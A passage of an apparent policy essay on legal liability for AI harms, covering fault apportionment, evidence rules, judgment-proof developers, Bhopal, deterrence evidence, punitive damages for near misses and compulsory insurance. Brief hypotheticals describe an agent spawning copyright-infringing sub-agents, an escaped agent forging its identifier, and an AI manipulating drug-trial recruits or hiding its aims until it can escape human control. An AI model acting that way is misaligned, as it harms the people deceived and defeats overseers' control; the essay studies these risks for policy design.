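In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose tracing responsibility through the chain instead. They would examine how an AI system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence about the people behind it. A graph of the connections between people, companies and AI systems would then help a court apportion blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user asked for nothing illegal, so a court would need to know which design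 choices made the copying likely.

This approach gives each company a reason to fix the part it controls, but it depends on evidence that may not exist. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would also divide liability according to each party's influence on the harmful output. But it acknowledges that when a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, several stages of development may have contributed without any of them being traceable to a specific decision.

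Suppose an agent does $2 million of harm. With full evidence, a jury would assign 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 20 percent to a firm that modified the model, and 30 percent to the deployer, which can pay only $500,000. If the deployer alone is liable, as under the forum proposal, the victim recovers $500,000. The victim would recover $1.9 million under several liability and the full $2 million under joint and several liability. But if the victim cannot prove that anyone was careless, they would recover nothing under either of those two rules and still recover $500,000 under the forum proposal.

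A legislature could combine the two approaches. The deployer would have to compensate the victim without proof of fault, and the victim could also sue any other company whose carelessness contributed to the harm. The deployer could claim contribution from those companies. There would still be arguments over each company's share, but mostly between firms that have the records.

### Evidence rules that could prevent another PEPCON

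Anat Lior told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability." If a self-driving car runs a red light, she argued, a court can infer fault from that alone. The inference works best when one company is responsible for the car. If one firm wrote the software, another made the sensors and a third ran the fleet, a court can infer that something went wrong but not which firm was at fault.

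At PEPCON, the parties fought over access to the site while the evidence deteriorated. AI evidence can disappear faster, because a company can delete logs or replace a model in minutes. A useful rule would require companies to keep records of an AI agent's instructions, actions and permissions, along with the exact version of the model, for a fixed period. After a serious incident, they would have to preserve these records without waiting for a lawsuit. They should store the records where the agent cannot alter them.

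Records also need to show whose agent was acting, since even OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agent at Hugging Face. If every agent carried an identifier linking it to its deployer and model, a victim could find the right company much sooner. An escaped agent might hide or forge its identifier, so investigators would still need to compare it with the logs of the networks and services the agent used.

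Victims and all the companies involved should have access to the same evidence, preferably through a neutral investigator who can protect trade secrets and users' private conversations. If a company destroys records or fails to keep those the law requires, a court could presume that the missing records would have shown that its system caused the harm, unless the company proves otherwise. This extends the reasoning in *Summers* to a firm responsible for the gap in the evidence. The presumption would not help much against someone who runs a published model on a private computer and keeps no logs, because the victim might never find out whom to sue.

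## Does liability prevent accidents too large for the firm to pay for?

Every liability rule depends on firms expecting to pay for the harm they cause. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too little money and insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. PEPCON was judgment-proof, with liability insurance that reportedly covered $1 million. The worst accidents that people fear from AI could make any developer judgment-proof too.

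### What a firm has to lose

A firm can't lose more than its total assets, so it treats any larger judgment as if it were for that amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for takes too little care and takes on too many risky projects.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion to lose has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion accident, and a precaution would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution is worth

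0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million

to society, but only

0.5% × $5 billion = $25 million

to the developer. If it costs $100 million, the developer will do without it, although society would come out $150 million ahead.

The same gap affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Without the precaution, the release causes an average of $500 million in harm, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million, so it would go ahead for a profit of $100 million. Strict liability is supposed to discourage activities that do more harm than good, but it largely fails to do so here.

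Ramakrishnan points out that the danger can grow after a first accident. A developer that expects a pending lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may rush to release another risky model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Whether negligence works better near bankruptcy

A careful firm owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. The same precaution can therefore save the firm more money under negligence. Shavell concluded that this makes the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence, and Ramakrishnan uses this conclusion to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes.

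One of his examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of doing $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programs. The table adds the cost of each program to the average cost of accidents, in millions of dollars:

| Safety program | Remaining risk | Cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced program | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive program |
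|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The comprehensive program is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced program if that is enough to satisfy a court. But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive program, and the developer would then choose the basic one. Complying would cost it $200 million, far more than the $50 million it expects to pay in damages if it doesn't.

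Negligence therefore helps only when the required care is cheap compared with what the firm has to lose. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, and his numbers support that preference, but on those numbers neither rule would lead to the safest choice. He also argues, more practically, that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing might save the company from bankruptcy.

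*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion from Shavell about the two rules. Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce a firm's assets. If care costs money instead, the firm would lose that money anyway if an accident bankrupted it, so care is effectively cheaper under strict liability. The reduction is small when accidents are rare. With a 0.5 percent chance of bankruptcy, the effective cost of the $50 million program falls by only $250,000.

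van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, mention a further limit on deterrence. Judges sometimes restrict a company's liability for very large harms because they consider such damages unfair or bad for society.

### What the victims of Bhopal received

On the night of December 2, 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of Union Carbide India Limited, which owned the plant. A 1985 law gave the Indian government the exclusive right to sue on behalf of the victims. After a judge in New York sent the litigation to India, the government claimed about $3.3 billion.

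In February 1989, Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million, about 14 percent of the claim. No court ever decided whether the company was liable. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) sets out the estimates behind the settlement and the higher figures that the government later relied on:

| | Estimate in 1989 | Later figure |
|---|---:|---:|
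| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Temporary disabilities | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injuries | 50,000 | 527,894 |

Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* gives an official total of 568,292 injured. The $470 million comes to about $820 for each person injured or killed, although victims eventually received more because the fund grew.

The Indian company had assets of about 1 billion rupees, or roughly $63 million at the settlement's exchange rate. The government would have had to collect anything more from Union Carbide through American courts. India's judges feared that those courts might refuse to enforce a judgment based on *M.C. Mehta*'s rule of absolute liability, the strictest form of liability, because American law had no such rule. The judges also wanted to get money quickly to thousands of destitute survivors.

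Several groups tried to reopen the settlement:

- **1991:** The Supreme Court upheld the payment but struck out a term that had ended criminal proceedings. It told the government to make up any shortfall and to buy medical insurance for about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance.
- **2007:** The court rejected a request by victims' organizations for a larger fund. The government had opposed the request.
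- **2010:** The government changed its position and asked for more money itself. DW puts the amount at about $952 million. The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* reports that the state government and some interest groups argued for $8.1 billion.

The court dismissed the government's petition in March 2023. It held that judges may set aside a settlement obtained by fraud but may not add to one that both sides accepted. It also thought the money had been enough. Interest and a stronger dollar had increased the fund, victims had received more than 30 billion rupees, and 500 million rupees remained unspent.

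Survivors still disagree. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reports that four of their organizations marched to the abandoned plant in December 2026 and demanded, among other things, a national commission to oversee long-term treatment. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reports one group's claim that the state had yet to seek compensation for contaminated soil and groundwater, either from Union Carbide or from Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001.

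The Bhopal plant's owner was judgment-proof, but its parent company had more money. Large firms can limit what they risk by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest tests in such a subsidiary. Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who can control what the firm does.

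### Evidence that liability prevents accidents

Most evidence on deterrence comes from ordinary accidents. Workers' compensation is useful to study because it made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault and because American states adopted it at different times.

In a 1976 study, the economist James Chelius compared states' death rates from machinery accidents in the early twentieth century with the national average. He found that the rates fell when states replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation. Fishback studied coal mines in roughly the same period and found that fatal accidents became more common after the change.

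The conflict probably comes from differences in the work. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine and check that it stayed there. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms, were usually paid by the ton, and made many safety decisions themselves. A mine owner might find it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise every miner. Better compensation may also have given miners less reason to slow down and take precautions.

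*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) uses a 1982 survey of American households and federal data on deaths at work to examine how fatality rates varied with workers' compensation benefits, which employers pay for through insurance premiums. Its estimates imply that deaths at work would rise by more than 20 percent without workers' compensation. This is the strongest of the three results for deterrence, but Viscusi and Moore could not observe a situation without any workers' compensation.

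Deterrent effects are hard to isolate from long-term trends. Econlib's *Job Safety* reports that deaths at work fell from 37 to 18 per 100,000 workers between 1933 and 1970, and attributes the decline largely to rising incomes, which led workers to demand safer jobs. A researcher who only compared death rates before and after a change in the law could mistake this trend for deterrence.

Driving offers evidence on what happens when liability falls, because some states reduced drivers' liability by adopting no-fault rules. In a 2004 study of all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that no-fault laws had increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. They also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, which suggests that insured drivers took less care.

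Oil spills are closer to the accidents at issue here because one spill can bankrupt a shipowner. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability, made them prove they could pay, and began to phase out single-hull tankers. Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters afterward, but the same law had changed both liability and tanker design. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in barge accidents. Safety regulation therefore probably explains a good part of the improvement, and it is unclear how much liability added.

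Even a firm that can pay for a disaster may cause one. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* explosion and oil spill. One accident cannot show how many others the threat of liability prevented, but this one is a reason to doubt that a developer as rich as Google would be safe just because it could afford the damages.

Together, the studies suggest that liability can reduce accidents when firms expect to pay and can control the danger. They provide much less evidence about catastrophes that would bankrupt the firm, because these are too rare to study in the same way.

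### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter developers from risking an accident that would bankrupt them or leave no working courts. He would make them pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they have been taking a much larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system that manages a drug trial has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to do this. Weil considers the case a near miss, because a system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. He would add punitive damages to the participants' compensation to reflect the risk of that larger disaster.

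Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion more harm than the developer could pay for, and that 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe. A court could charge

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

for each near miss, and the developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk. But if only 10 near misses happened for every catastrophe, the charge would have to be $100 billion. A developer with $10 billion could not pay it, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

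Weil acknowledges that his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. It would fail against a system that hides its aims until it can achieve them, because there would be no smaller accidents for which to punish the developer. Courts would also have very little evidence for estimating the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If a court assumed 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe when the true number was 100, the developer would pay only a tenth of the right amount.

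The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award that came on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. A $1 billion punitive award to a participant whose injuries are worth $500,000 would be 2,000 times her compensation. On the Court's reasoning, she could expect at most about $4.5 million in punitive damages.

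The limit is not absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court allowed $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. Weil's proposal also relies on harm that could have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Almost all of the $1 trillion in the example would fall on other people.

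Punitive damages also normally require outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. A developer that had taken every known precaution might not have to pay punitive damages, even if it was strictly liable for the participants' injuries.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by making the developer pay the state a penalty for each near miss, under a formula set in advance. The penalty would not have to be proportionate to one participant's injuries, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply, and someone would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

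### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm pay for a catastrophe in advance, through its premiums. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. If the developer with $5 billion insured against the full $50 billion loss, 90% of its premium would pay for damage it would otherwise leave to the victims. The law would have to require the insurance, as it does for injuries at work and nuclear accidents.

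With a 1 percent chance of the accident, a fair premium would be $500 million. The precaution that halves the risk would reduce the premium to $250 million. The developer would save $250 million, which is what the precaution is worth to society, so it would be willing to spend $100 million on it.

Insurance encourages the developer to take the precaution only if the insurer can tell whether it has been taken. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. Full insurance could even make the developer less careful than it would be with no insurance, because it would no longer risk losing its own $5 billion.

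Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets may be better in this situation, because their own money would still be at stake. But a minimum can exclude firms that ought to operate. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but does about $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out operators that could easily pay for the average harm. Similarly, a $50 billion requirement would exclude all but a few AI developers.

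Compulsory insurance can also keep worthwhile firms out of business if they cannot afford the premium. Shavell therefore concluded that the best amount of required coverage may be less than the full possible loss, even though some harm would then go uncompensated.

Insurers cannot easily check how careful an AI developer is. They can confirm that a developer ran certain tests, but they cannot yet tell how much those tests reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Weil thinks regulators would probably need better ways to test models before they could set insurance requirements, because they would have to estimate the most harm a system was likely to cause.

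Verisk, which drafts standard insurance policies, introduced optional wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. A business that relies on its ordinary policy could therefore have no cover for a chatbot's mistakes. But specialist firms such as Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sell policies for losses caused by AI systems that perform badly.

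The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. $300 million would pay for only 0.6 percent of the damage from a $50 billion accident. A law that required full private insurance might therefore stop frontier development unless the government provided some of it.

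### When liability discourages firms from looking for danger

Liability tends to discourage testing, which Ramakrishnan thinks is especially serious for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

Liability can also affect how a developer releases a model. If the developer hosts the model, its records may show that a criminal used it to plan a cyberattack, but if the developer publishes the model, victims will often be unable to prove which model the criminal used. The developer may therefore face fewer lawsuits if it chooses the more dangerous release. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does nothing to offset this incentive, whereas under negligence a jury could decide that publishing the model was itself careless.

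The punitive damages Weil proposes could make the problem worse. If each near miss might cost a developer $1 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to hide near misses or avoid finding out about them.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for a developer that is liable for an accident and did any of the following:

- failed to discover and disclose the accident, or to take reasonable steps to do so
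- failed to have competent, independent outsiders investigate its risks regularly
- caused a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution might have prevented it.

Extra damages do little to deter a company that the accident would bankrupt anyway. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan suggests making officers and directors personally liable if the company did not use outside investigators or omitted a precaution that a rival took. Officers and directors could never pay for a $50 billion accident, but the risk of losing their savings could still make them careful. Many would probably ask the company for insurance or higher pay in return, which would weaken the effect unless the law limited such arrangements.

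Protected incident reports would reward people for reporting safety problems, rather than punish them for failing to. American aviation has used them since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally does not fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

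A law for AI could bar plaintiffs from using a developer's incident report as evidence, as the law already does with the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions. It should protect only the report, not the underlying logs and test results. Otherwise, a developer could hide damaging evidence by attaching it to a report, and victims would find it even harder to prove their cases. The developer would still take some risk by reporting, since victims could use the report to find other evidence.

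Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law would fully solve the problem. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate their models' risks and gives officials or independent experts the power to check that they have done so properly. Developers could then no longer protect themselves by choosing not to investigate those risks.
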